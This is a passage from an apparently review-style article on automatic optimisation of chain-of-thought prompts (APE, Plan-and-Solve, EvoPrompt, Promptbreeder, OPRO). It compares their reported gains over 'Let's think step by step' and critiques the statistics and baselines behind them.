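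With one exemplar, accuracy was 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second, because the model rarely copied the "####" format. With sixteen exemplars, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. An experimenter who used only the first method would conclude that the fifteen extra exemplars had raised accuracy by 78 points, although accuracy by the second method fell by 2.4 points.

The direct-answering baseline also depends on whether the model can reason before answering. Kojima and colleagues began the reply with "The answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. Chat model users usually just ask for the answer, and the model may write out its reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared these two baselines in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. For the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer alone. For the forced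 baseline, they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens.

Even when told not to show working, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time. In a sample of long answers to GSM8K problems, 63% contained at least one step towards the answer. This can have a large effect on the measured gain. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from "Let's think step by step" on competition mathematics when the baseline was requested answers, and 16.0 points when it was forced answers.

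*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports an even wider gap on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems. Two models scored 28% and 46% when they could write freely, but both scored 0% when they had to complete a fixed answer phrase.

Kojima and colleagues' baseline is close to the forced kind, so their gains come from comparing written steps with almost none. That comparison suits a study of whether the steps help. Someone deciding whether to add the phrase to an existing prompt would do better to test that prompt with and without it. Ariel and colleagues similarly advise measuring gains under the request a team will use.

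### Sixteen phrases on one benchmark

Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases in place of the trigger, using text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. Of the sixteen phrases, nine encouraged reasoning and seven were misleading or irrelevant.

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
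| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Seven misleading or irrelevant phrases | near 17.7 or below |
| Direct answering | 17.7 |

The misleading phrases included "Don't think. Just feel." and "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." The second contains the whole trigger but gave almost none of its benefit. The model followed it rather literally on Megan's candy problem, where it worked out an answer of 3 days, labelled that answer incorrect and gave 4 instead. The trigger's effect therefore depends on the meaning of the whole instruction.

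The irrelevant phrases included "It's a beautiful day" and "Abrakadabra!" After "Abrakadabra!", the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days. In the second call it answered 2, which the program marked as correct, so even the low scores at the bottom of the table include some luck.

Small changes in wording could greatly affect the score. Leaving out "step by step" lowered the score by 21 points, and adding "be realistic and" lowered it by 8. These effects are hard to predict from the meaning of the words, which is a good reason to search for wording by experiment.

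Kojima and colleagues presented this comparison as a robustness check, but it also amounts to a small search by hand. "Let's think step by step" had the highest score of sixteen candidates on the same 600 problems that gave the headline result of 78.7%. The prompt was therefore already lightly optimised, and its score may be slightly inflated by selection.

The inflation is probably small. The trigger beat "First," by only 8 problems out of 600, well within chance. If the two phrases were equally good and their errors independent, reporting the higher score would overstate that phrase's accuracy by about 0.9 points on average, and by less if they tended to fail on the same problems. That hardly affects a gain of 61 points over direct answering. The phrase comparison didn't use the other eleven datasets, so the large gains on GSM8K and the symbolic tasks don't depend on it.

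The choice of phrase matters more when the trigger serves as the baseline for an optimiser. The nine phrases that encouraged reasoning had a median score of 70.8%, so an optimiser's gain would look about 8 points larger against a typical phrase than against the best one, "Let's think step by step". With text-davinci-002, an optimiser that beats this phrase on MultiArith has beaten the best of several reasonable attempts by people, but the ranking could differ on another model.

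Kojima and colleagues offered the phrase as a minimal baseline to try before writing exemplars or training a model on a task. They left open how to find better phrases automatically, and within months other researchers were using language models to propose them.

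## Searching for a better trigger by paraphrase and mutation: APE, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

Later in 2022, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to search for a phrase that would beat "Let's think step by step". Their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), found one with which text-davinci-002 solved 82.0% of the MultiArith problems, up from 78.7%, and 43.0% of those in GSM8K, up from 40.7%. Gains this small are close to what chance can produce. In 2023, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder generated new prompts from old ones over many rounds and reported larger gains, but some of their comparisons are less fair than they look.

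### How APE works

APE starts from solved examples of a task, such as words with their plurals, and works out an instruction that fits them.

1. The program shows a model five inputs with their correct outputs. It says that a friend produced the outputs by following an instruction, and the model completes the sentence "The instruction was". Repeated sampling gives about 50 candidates.
2. The scorer model follows each candidate on a small subset of the training examples. The score is usually accuracy, though it can also be the probability that the model gives to the correct answers.
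3. The program drops the weak candidates, tests the rest on a fresh subset and updates their average scores. It repeats this until only a few remain, then scores those on the whole training set.
4. Optionally, a model paraphrases the best candidates, and the program scores the paraphrases too.

The third step saves computation because the program tests poor candidates on only a few questions before dropping them. The fourth step, paraphrasing, raised the general quality of the pool for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left this step out by default.

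On a rhyming task, the search found an instruction that scored 100% without asking for a rhyme. It told the model to capitalise the first letter of the word. The model gave back the same word, and the scoring program accepted it because every word rhymes with itself. An instruction that asked for a rhyme scored 55%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested APE on 21 BIG-Bench tasks, where its instructions beat the default human ones on 13, tied on four and lost on four. The model answered directly with both sets of instructions, so these results don't show whether APE can improve on a reasoning prompt.

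### The search for a new trigger

To find a new trigger, Zhou and colleagues changed what the search maximised. They collected chains of thought that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and threw out those that ended in a wrong answer. APE then looked for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining chains as likely as possible. If Rᵢ is the correct chain for question Qᵢ, the target is

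$$\hat{\rho} = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(R_i \mid Q_i, \rho)$$

The winner opens with "Let's work this out in a step by step way".

This target favours phrases that resemble the original, because it rewards a phrase for making the model repeat what it wrote after the original. If the chains had been random samples and the wrong ones had been kept, no phrase could beat the original on average, because text drawn from a probability distribution has its highest expected log-likelihood under that same distribution (Gibbs' inequality).

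Removing the wrong chains means another phrase can outscore the original trigger by making correct chains more likely and incorrect ones less likely. But a phrase that led the model to a different and more accurate method would still score badly. The search also makes no use of the problems that the model got wrong with the original trigger, because their chains are no longer in the data.

### Testing the gains against chance

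With the new phrase, the model solved about 20 more of MultiArith's 600 problems and about 30 more of GSM8K's 1,319. Whether these gains are statistically significant depends on the share of problems solved with one phrase but not the other, which Zhou and colleagues did not report. If that share were 20% on both benchmarks, the gain would have to reach 3.6 percentage points on MultiArith and 2.4 on GSM8K to be significant. The actual gains were slightly smaller, at 3.3 and 2.3 points. Both would be significant if the share were below about 17%.

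These two near misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be if these were the only datasets. Zhou and colleagues ran the phrase on all twelve of Kojima and colleagues' datasets, and it improved on the original in six, about what one would expect from two equally good phrases. It nearly matched the original on four others. The remaining two were Shuffled Objects and Last Letters, which they thought were hard to improve with a general phrase.

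The baseline scores come from Kojima and colleagues' paper. Zhou and colleagues describe no held-out split for the trigger search, but this matters less than usual because they selected the phrase by the likelihood of the reasoning chains rather than by the phrase's accuracy.

APE's prompts may also suit only the model they were made for. On six simpler tasks, instructions APE found for InstructGPT worked much less well on the original GPT-3, and vice versa.

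### Plan-and-Solve, a longer trigger written by hand

People also kept writing triggers by hand. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the 46 of 100 GSM8K problems that GPT-3 got wrong with "Let's think step by step". They attributed 27 of the errors to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to a missing step and 7 to miscalculation.

Their new trigger, PS, begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to list the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and be careful with the arithmetic. The team ran every prompt in this table on text-davinci-003.

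| Prompt | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4 | 83.8 |
| PS | 58.2 | 87.2 |
| PS+ | 59.3 | 91.8 |
| Eight reasoning exemplars | 58.4 | 93.6 |

PS+ beat the trigger by 8 points on MultiArith, well beyond chance. Its 2.9-point gain on GSM8K also exceeds the 2.4-point threshold above, but that threshold is valid only for a wording chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues tried several wordings on each dataset and reported the best.

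Some of the other wordings did worse than the original trigger. One that told the model to extract the variables first, without making a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K. On Coin Flip, six wordings scored between 70.6% and 99.6%, while the original trigger scored 96.8%. On AddSub, two versions of PS+ that differed only in the word "complete" and in saying "numeral" instead of "numerical" scored 87.8% and 92.2%. PS+ therefore came from a small search by hand, and its scores are probably a little inflated.

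PS+ seems to help mainly by reducing missing-step errors, which fell from 12 to 7 in the sample of 100 problems, while misunderstandings stayed at 27. Taking a majority vote over ten replies made much more difference than changing the wording. It raised accuracy on GSM8K to 70.7% with the original trigger and 73.7% with PS+.

### EvoPrompt

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, applied evolutionary algorithms to prompts. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and alter them to make new ones, and discard the weakest. In EvoPrompt, GPT-3.5 does the combining and altering, following written directions. One version, the genetic algorithm, works like this:

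1. The program picks two parent prompts at random, giving better-scoring prompts a higher chance.
2. GPT-3.5 combines them into one new prompt (crossover).
3. GPT-3.5 changes some of the new prompt's wording (mutation).
4. After making ten new prompts this way, the program scores them, adds them to the existing ten and keeps the best ten of the twenty.

A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total score of the population. If all ten prompts score near 70%, each has a chance of about 10%, so the better ones are only slightly more likely to be chosen. Most of the selection happens in the last step.

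The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for optimising lists of numbers that adds a scaled difference between two solutions to a third, giving a + F(b − c). GPT-3.5 finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with an existing prompt, and the new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. The idea is that wording shared by surviving prompts is probably useful and should stay.

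Some of the winning prompts show the effect of crossover. For example, the best prompt for Date Understanding begins "Be realistic and practical like a detective", which joins two phrases that Kojima and colleagues had tried on MultiArith.

Guo and colleagues tested EvoPrompt on BIG-Bench Hard with text-davinci-003. They put the same three reasoning exemplars in every prompt and varied only the trigger, so the baseline was a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt with "Let's think step by step" added. They ran all four prompts themselves.

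| Trigger, used with three reasoning exemplars | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 71.49 |
| APE's phrase | 71.85 |
| EvoPrompt, genetic algorithm | 74.18 |
| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | 75.03 |

These averages cover about 6,500 questions. If two prompts disagreed on 20% of them, the gap would need to be about 1.1 points to be significant. APE's phrase led the original by 0.4 points, so its small advantage on text-davinci-002 did not clearly carry over to this model and benchmark. EvoPrompt searched for a separate trigger for each task, while APE's single phrase came from an earlier search, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

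EvoPrompt's gains of 2.7 and 3.5 points look significant, but the final test probably included questions used in the search. For each task, Guo and colleagues took 50 questions from the test set to guide the search. Nearly all the scores they list for the winning prompts on full-sized tasks are multiples of 0.4%, or one question in 250, as they would be if the final test used all 250 questions, including those 50.

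A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 70%. A score on 50 questions then has a standard error of 6.5 points. The search scores about 110 prompts, and the best score would be about 16 points too high if the errors were independent, or about 11 points too high if they had a correlation of 0.5. The 50 questions make up a fifth of the final test, so the winner's test score would rise by 2 to 3 points without any real improvement. All the prompts share the same exemplars, so the correlation could well be higher, which would make the inflation smaller.

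Selection could therefore account for much of the average gain, but it cannot explain the largest gain on a single task, which was 25 points. Guo and colleagues ran the search only once per task, so how much the results would vary between runs is unclear.

Some of the winning triggers also suggest that luck played a part. On a task about altering film and band names for comic effect, the winner was "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." On multi-step arithmetic, the winner was "Before we dive into the answer," one of Kojima and colleagues' phrases, unchanged, which had scored 23 points below "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith. The exact trigger may not matter much when the prompt already contains three worked examples.

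Guo and colleagues tested neither GSM8K nor Plan-and-Solve, though Yang and colleagues later compared EvoPrompt with their own optimiser, OPRO.

### Promptbreeder

In EvoPrompt, the directions for altering prompts stay the same throughout the search. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let these directions evolve as well. Each of the 50 members of the population has two task prompts, which the model uses one after the other on each question, and a mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." If P is a task prompt and M a mutation prompt, the model makes a new task prompt by continuing the two joined together:

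$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

Sometimes the program changes the mutation prompt first, with the help of a third prompt, H:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately applies the new mutation prompt to the member's task prompt. If the resulting task prompt scores well, the mutation prompt is more likely to survive with it.

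Promptbreeder starts from a plain description of the task, which the model rewrites using a randomly chosen mutation prompt and "thinking style". One of the 39 thinking styles is "Let's think step by step", so the search can use the hand-written trigger from the beginning. The program then repeatedly picks two candidate prompts, compares their accuracy on 100 random training questions, and replaces the less accurate one with a mutated copy of the other.

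Promptbreeder uses nine kinds of mutation. One gives the model a correct solution and asks what instruction could have led to it. Another lists the current prompts from worst to best and has the model continue the list. The program falsely tells the model that the list runs from best to worst, because otherwise the new prompt was too similar to the last one in the list.

Fernando and colleagues found that new prompts scored higher than their parents on GSM8K 42% of the time when the program wrote a new mutation prompt from scratch, and 12% of the time with ordinary mutation. The difference suggests that changing the mutation prompts helps the search. But scores based on 100 questions are noisy, so a new prompt exactly as good as its parent would also score higher almost half the time. Even the 42% rate therefore does not prove steady improvement.

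A run usually took 1,000 to 2,000 such evaluations, which meant answering 100,000 to 200,000 questions. EvoPrompt used about 5,000 questions per task. Fernando and colleagues did at least test the winning prompt on separate questions. They did not use BIG-Bench Hard, but their GSM8K comparison includes several hand-written prompts.

| Prompt | Model | GSM8K (%) | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
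| "Let's think step by step" | text-davinci-003 | 56.4 | Copied from Wang and colleagues |
| Eight reasoning exemplars | text-davinci-003 | 58.4 | Copied from Wang and colleagues |
| PS+ | text-davinci-003 | 59.3 | Copied from Wang and colleagues |
| PS+ | PaLM 2-L | 60.5 | Own run |
| APE's phrase | PaLM 2-L | 77.9 | Own run |
| OPRO's "Take a deep breath" instruction | PaLM 2-L | 80.2 | Yang and colleagues' published score |
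| Promptbreeder, no exemplars | PaLM 2-L | 83.9 | Own run |
| Promptbreeder, with worked solutions | PaLM 2-L | 83.5 | Own run |

Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 27.5 points above "Let's think step by step", but the two scores come from different models. Fernando and colleagues did not run the trigger or the hand-written exemplars on PaLM 2-L, so their results do not show how much Promptbreeder improved on either. Yang and colleagues did run the trigger on that model, and it scored 8 points below their own instruction. If the two teams' set-ups were comparable, Promptbreeder's gain over the trigger was about 12 points.

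Among the prompts that Fernando and colleagues ran themselves, Promptbreeder's beat APE's by 6 points and PS+ by 23, and both gaps are too large to be chance. The low score of PS+ is odd, because it had beaten the original trigger on text-davinci-003. A limit on the length of the model's solutions may explain it. Some solutions in the paper break off in the middle of a sum, and such a limit would particularly hurt PS+, which makes the model list quantities and write a plan before calculating.

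The prompt that scored 83.9% was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second task prompt was blank. PaLM 2-L was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have continued the word with worked steps because solutions in its training text are written that way. On MultiArith, the best pair of prompts scored 99.7%, and the first was the original task description followed by "Let's think step by step".

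When Promptbreeder could also put correct worked solutions in the prompt, the instructions often turned into nonsense. The first task prompt in one SVAMP run was a pair of dates, "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013". Fernando and colleagues concluded that in such cases the worked solutions mattered more than the instructions.

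## Optimising from a record of past scores: OPRO and "Take a deep breath"

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the optimiser model a list of the best prompts so far with their scores and asks for a better one. EvoPrompt instead gives the model a few existing prompts to recombine, without their scores. OPRO's search produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this instruction, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The gain was half as large on a second scorer model, and later teams that ran OPRO on other models sometimes ended up with a prompt worse than "Let's think step by step".

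### How OPRO works

The optimiser model receives a long prompt, called the meta-prompt, with three parts:

- the 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy rounded to a whole number, sorted from worst to best
- three solved problems, picked at random from the training questions, with a marker where the instruction will go
- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

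At each step, the program sends the meta-prompt eight times and gets eight new instructions. The scorer model answers the training questions using each instruction, and the program adds the results to the record. A run lasts 200 steps by default.

The training questions are a random 3.5% of GSM8K's training set (about 260 problems) or 20% of a BIG-Bench Hard task (usually 50 questions). A full run scores up to 1,600 instructions on these questions, which takes up to 420,000 rollouts on GSM8K or 80,000 on a BIG-Bench Hard task. EvoPrompt used about 5,000 rollouts per task.

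Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the meta-prompt one at a time, running each search three times. Listing the instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse order or a random one, perhaps because a model tends to imitate what is near the end of its prompt. Leaving out the scores or the sample problems made the results worse, but ten sample problems were no better than three. In a separate trial, they replaced the random sample problems with ones answered wrongly under earlier instructions, which made little difference.

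Imitating past high-scoring instructions can also slow the search. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) traces an OPRO run on a task about how two statements relate to each other. The new instructions mostly kept the meaning of the old ones and improved slowly.

### From "Let's solve the problem" to "Take a deep breath"

The run that produced the "deep breath" instruction used a version of PaLM 2-L trained to follow instructions as the optimiser. The scorer was the original PaLM 2-L, which had no such training, so the program placed each instruction at the start of the answer for the scorer to continue.

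| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "Let's solve the problem." | 60.5 |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." | 63.2 |
| 4 | "Let's break it down!" | 71.3 |
| 5 | "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 73.9 |
| 6 | "Let's do the math!" | 78.2 |
| 107 | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first six steps, after fewer than 50 new instructions. The next hundred steps added 2 points, or about five of the 260 training problems. The difference was larger on the 1,319 test problems, where "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3% and the "deep breath" instruction 80.2%.

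The record of past scores seems to have helped. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the same optimiser model the usual sample problems, but a record containing only the seed and its score, and had it write 50 instructions at once. None of them beat "Let's solve the problem", which scores 60.8% on the test set. The ordinary search found "Let's do the math!" after writing about as many instructions. On Sports Understanding, the best of 50 instructions written at once scored 80.0% on the test set, while OPRO reached 84.5% by its fourth step.

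### The gain over hand-written prompts

The second scorer model was text-bison, a PaLM 2 model trained to follow instructions. This table gives GSM8K test scores for both scorers, and each OPRO row lists the optimiser model.

| Prompt | PaLM 2-L (%) | text-bison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| APE's phrase | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
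| OPRO, instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| OPRO, the scorer model itself | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-3.5 | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-4 | 74.5 | 62.7 |

On PaLM 2-L, the best instruction beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points. A gap of 3.4 points would be significant even if the two prompts produced different results on 40% of the problems. Measured against the seed prompt, the gain looks more than twice as large, at 19.4 points.

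The score is probably a little too high, because Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, which means they chose it on the same questions they used to score it. If they tested 20 equally good instructions, picking the best would add about 2 points at most, so selection cannot explain a gain of 8 points.

The evidence on text-bison is weaker. The best instruction, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", beat the trigger by 4.1 points and APE's phrase by 2.9. Choosing by test score could account for most of the 2.9-point gap. The best instruction also came after the question, while the hand-written phrases came before it. The team did not report the trigger's score in the later position, so part of the gain may come from the difference in position. Of the other three searches, one beat the trigger by 2 points, one equalled it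 and one fell below it.

The gain may be smaller partly because text-bison needs less prompting to write out its reasoning steps. It scored 56.8% with an empty prompt, compared with 34.0% for PaLM 2-L.

Yang and colleagues also state that their best instructions match few-shot chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM 2-L. Their tables of GSM8K results don't include a few-shot prompt, so readers can't see how close the two are. If the claim is right, an instruction found by the search works about as well without exemplars as a few solved problems written out by a person.

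### Small changes in wording

The advantage of APE's phrase over the original trigger did not carry over reliably from one model to another. The phrase scored slightly higher on text-davinci-002, the model for which Zhou and colleagues found it, but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. On text-bison it was ahead by 1.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The phrase's score can also vary widely with the experimental set-up. In the Promptbreeder experiments, Fernando and colleagues also tested it on PaLM 2-L and got 77.9% on GSM8K, 19 points more than Yang and colleagues did. The two teams' scores are evidently not comparable, even for the same phrase and the same named model. Promptbreeder's 83.9%, against OPRO's 80.2%, is therefore not good evidence that it found a better prompt, and its gain over the trigger remains unknown.

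Phrases with nearly the same meaning could score very differently in the same set-up. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines the two but scored only 49.4%. It trailed "Let's think step by step." by 22 points, more than the best optimised instruction gained over it.

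The measured gain therefore depends heavily on which of these phrases is the baseline. If the hand-written baseline had been the phrase that scored 49.4%, OPRO's measured gain would have been 31 points.

### Where the gains on BIG-Bench Hard come from

Yang and colleagues ran a separate search on each of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, starting from an empty prompt. With instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L as the optimiser model, the resulting instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

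Those counts correspond to accuracy over all questions, including the 20% used to guide the search. On the held-out questions alone, the instructions beat the trigger by more than 5 points on 17 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 10 with text-bison. The average held-out gain over all 23 tasks was still large, at 15 points with PaLM 2-L and 10 with text-bison.

Much of the gain comes from tasks where the trigger is a poor baseline. With PaLM 2-L, the empty prompt outscored the trigger on 11 of the 23 tasks. The table gives held-out scores for eight tasks, chosen to show different sources of gain and loss.

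| Task | Optimised instruction | Empty (%) | Trigger (%) | Optimised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | The opening of a list that gives each object and its number | 27.0 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | The rules for the order of operations | 3.5 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | The usual order of English adjectives | 89.0 | 75.0 | 96.0 |
| Movie Recommendation | A statement that the model has compared the films by genre, plot, cast and so on | 83.0 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
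| Ruin Names (humorous edits of names) | "Which is the funniest pun on the artist or movie name?" | 76.5 | 55.0 | 88.0 |
| Word Sorting | "Alphabetical order of given words:" | 22.5 | 4.5 | 54.5 |
| Penguins in a Table | "Here is my new text:" | 69.2 | 64.1 | 71.8 |
| Tracking Seven Shuffled Objects | A made-up answer about who has which ball | 23.5 | 61.5 | 16.5 |

On Movie Recommendation, the model has to pick the film most similar to four others. When PaLM 2-L optimised its own prompt, the search returned "The best film:", which scored 88.4% over all questions. That was 34 points above the trigger (54.4%) but only 6 above the empty prompt (82.4%). The task calls for a judgement of taste rather than a calculation, and a prompt that led straight to an answer worked better than one that asked for steps.

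With text-bison, the trigger and the empty prompt both scored about 64% on Movie Recommendation, so the trigger did not lower the score in this case. An instruction to choose a highly rated film with a similar rating and the same release year scored 91.6%. Unlike the two baselines, it included information about how to choose.

Choosing the better of the trigger and an empty prompt for each task gives a stronger baseline. Against this baseline, OPRO's average gain falls from 15 points to just under 10 with PaLM 2-L, and from 10 to about 6 with text-bison. Between a third and two-fifths of the measured gain therefore came from not using the trigger on tasks where it scored lower than an empty prompt. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the choice between the two prompts uses scores on the held-out test questions.

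Disambiguation QA alone adds almost 3 points to the average gain over the trigger on text-bison. On this multiple-choice task about which noun a pronoun refers to, the trigger scored 6.0%, the empty prompt 68.5% and the optimised instruction 73.0%. The trigger's score is far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program could not parse most of the answers.

Some instructions gave the model task-specific guidance as well as avoiding a bad baseline. The one for Object Counting beat the trigger by 40 points. It makes the model list each object with its number before adding up, which is a chain of thought fitted to the task. The instructions for Hyperbaton and Multi-Step Arithmetic state rules that the model needs. A general phrase cannot include such rules, but a person who knew the task could have written them. Yang and colleagues did not test hand-written instructions like these.

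The Penguins instruction looks like a stray phrase that the optimiser model used to introduce its reply. It beat the empty prompt by three questions out of 117, so it probably did nothing useful.

On the shuffled-objects task, OPRO's instruction, a false statement about who holds which ball, scored 45 points below the trigger. The trigger was also far ahead on the 50 training questions, at 58% against 32%, so the small training set alone does not explain the gap. The search started from an empty prompt and did not find anything as good as the trigger. Including the trigger among the starting prompts would have prevented this loss. Another search, with GPT-3.5 as the optimiser model and "Let's solve the problem" as the seed, reached 63.5%.

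### Scores on the training questions

Yang and colleagues note that their instructions often scored 5 to 20 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. On Causal Judgement, for example, the optimised instruction for PaLM 2-L scored 84.8% in training and 58.0% on the test.

Picking the highest of up to 1,600 noisy scores on 50 questions could easily produce gaps of this size. Over all 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L, the optimised instructions scored an average of 8.6 points higher in training than on the test, compared with 3.4 points higher for the trigger and 0.3 points lower for the empty prompt. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions therefore explain only part of the gap for the optimised instructions.

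The search can still work with inflated scores if the inflation is similar for all candidates, because their ranking then stays roughly the same. Yang and colleagues tested this with a validation set as large as the training set. Accuracy on the two sets rose and fell together, so they did not use a validation set in their main experiments. They suggest that more training questions and fewer steps might reduce the inflation.

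### Other datasets and other starting points

The "deep breath" instruction also beat the trigger on two mathematics datasets that were not used in the search. With PaLM 2-L, it scored 95.3% on MultiArith and 54.3% on AQuA, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for the trigger. The MultiArith result is good evidence that the gain on GSM8K did not come only from picking the prompt with the best test score.

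For text-bison, Yang and colleagues tested a longer instruction that invites the model to solve the problem together with the user. It scored 96.8% on MultiArith, against 92.5% for the trigger, and 37.8% on AQuA, against 31.9%. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the second gain could be chance. The instruction only matched the trigger on GSM8K, the dataset used for the search.

These results concern transfer between datasets. "Large Language Models as Optimizers" does not report how the "deep breath" instruction scored on text-bison, or how text-bison's best instruction scored on PaLM 2-L.

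"Let's think step by step" was also a good starting prompt when PaLM 2-L was the scorer model on GSM8K. Searches that began with it stayed ahead of those that began with "Let's solve the problem" or an empty prompt. A weak seed fills the record with poor examples, and the optimiser model needs several steps to replace them. With text-bison as the scorer, the starting prompt made little difference. The main experiments used the weaker seeds, so they may understate what OPRO can find from a good hand-written prompt.

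### OPRO against EvoPrompt

Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with both versions of EvoPrompt, using GPT-3.5 as the optimiser model. On GSM8K, all the searches started from "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." OPRO's prompts improved steadily, while those from both versions of EvoPrompt got worse. On Sports Understanding, where the starting prompts named the task, the differential-evolution version of EvoPrompt found better prompts, though less steadily than OPRO.

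The likely reason is that EvoPrompt never shows the optimiser model a sample problem, and the two generic phrases it started from did not indicate that the task was mathematics. But the comparison put EvoPrompt at a disadvantage, because Guo and colleagues had designed it to start from ten prompts, including good hand-written ones.

Later comparisons differ on whether OPRO or EvoPrompt is better. In *GreenTEA* (2025), OPRO scored 88.1% on GSM8K, EvoPrompt 86.3% and a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt 82.4%. The standard errors over three runs were 0.6 to 1.2 points, so both optimisers clearly beat the hand-written prompt, but OPRO's lead over EvoPrompt could be chance. On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO scored 79.6%, EvoPrompt 80.1% and the hand-written prompt 77.5%. The standard errors were 1.3 to 2.1 points, so none of these differences is significant.

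Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, found a large difference in the opposite direction. They ran several optimisers on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and limited each search to one million tokens. EvoPrompt's prompt scored 91.0% on GSM8K and OPRO's 69.7%, while three unoptimised prompts averaged 78.1%. A million tokens covers only a few thousand worked solutions, about a hundredth of the number in a full OPRO run, so this result mainly applies to small token budgets. Both optimisers also started with prompts generated from a task description, which removed EvoPrompt's earlier handicap.

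### Re-runs on other models

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, tested whether OPRO also works with smaller models. They used the same model as optimiser and scorer, ran each search for 100 steps, and tested the result on GSM8K. Their few-shot baseline was the trigger with two solved problems from the training set.

| Model | Trigger (%) | Trigger and two exemplars (%) | OPRO (%) | OPRO's instruction |
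|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | "Let's think about" |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 | A long request for precision and a rigorous method |

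OPRO beat the trigger by 5.6 points on Gemini Pro, the largest model. It did worse than the trigger on three of the four smaller models, including by 11 points on Llama 2 70B. Zhang and colleagues concluded that small models are not capable enough to improve their own prompts.

That is plausible, but the gains and losses do not follow model size very closely. Llama 2 7B gained as much as Gemini Pro, from a phrase unrelated to the problems, while the model ten times its size lost the most. Scoring the trigger as one of the search's candidates would have been a simpler precaution and would also have avoided most of the losses, since the search would then have been unlikely to return an instruction 11 points worse.

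The wording of the meta-prompt also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of the request for a new instruction with Llama 2 13B, the results ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. OPRO replaces a hand-written trigger with an automatic search, but someone still has to write the request used in that search. On Gemini Pro, the OPRO search took about 21 hours, compared with 4 for testing the trigger.

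A stronger optimiser model can help a small scorer model. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions for Llama 2 7B. On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO scored 33.3%, compared with 29.9% for the trigger and 30.5% for an empty prompt. On GSM8K, OPRO scored 26.7% and the trigger 24.0%. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests three runs on 100 questions. With so few questions, the 2.7-point gain is well within chance.

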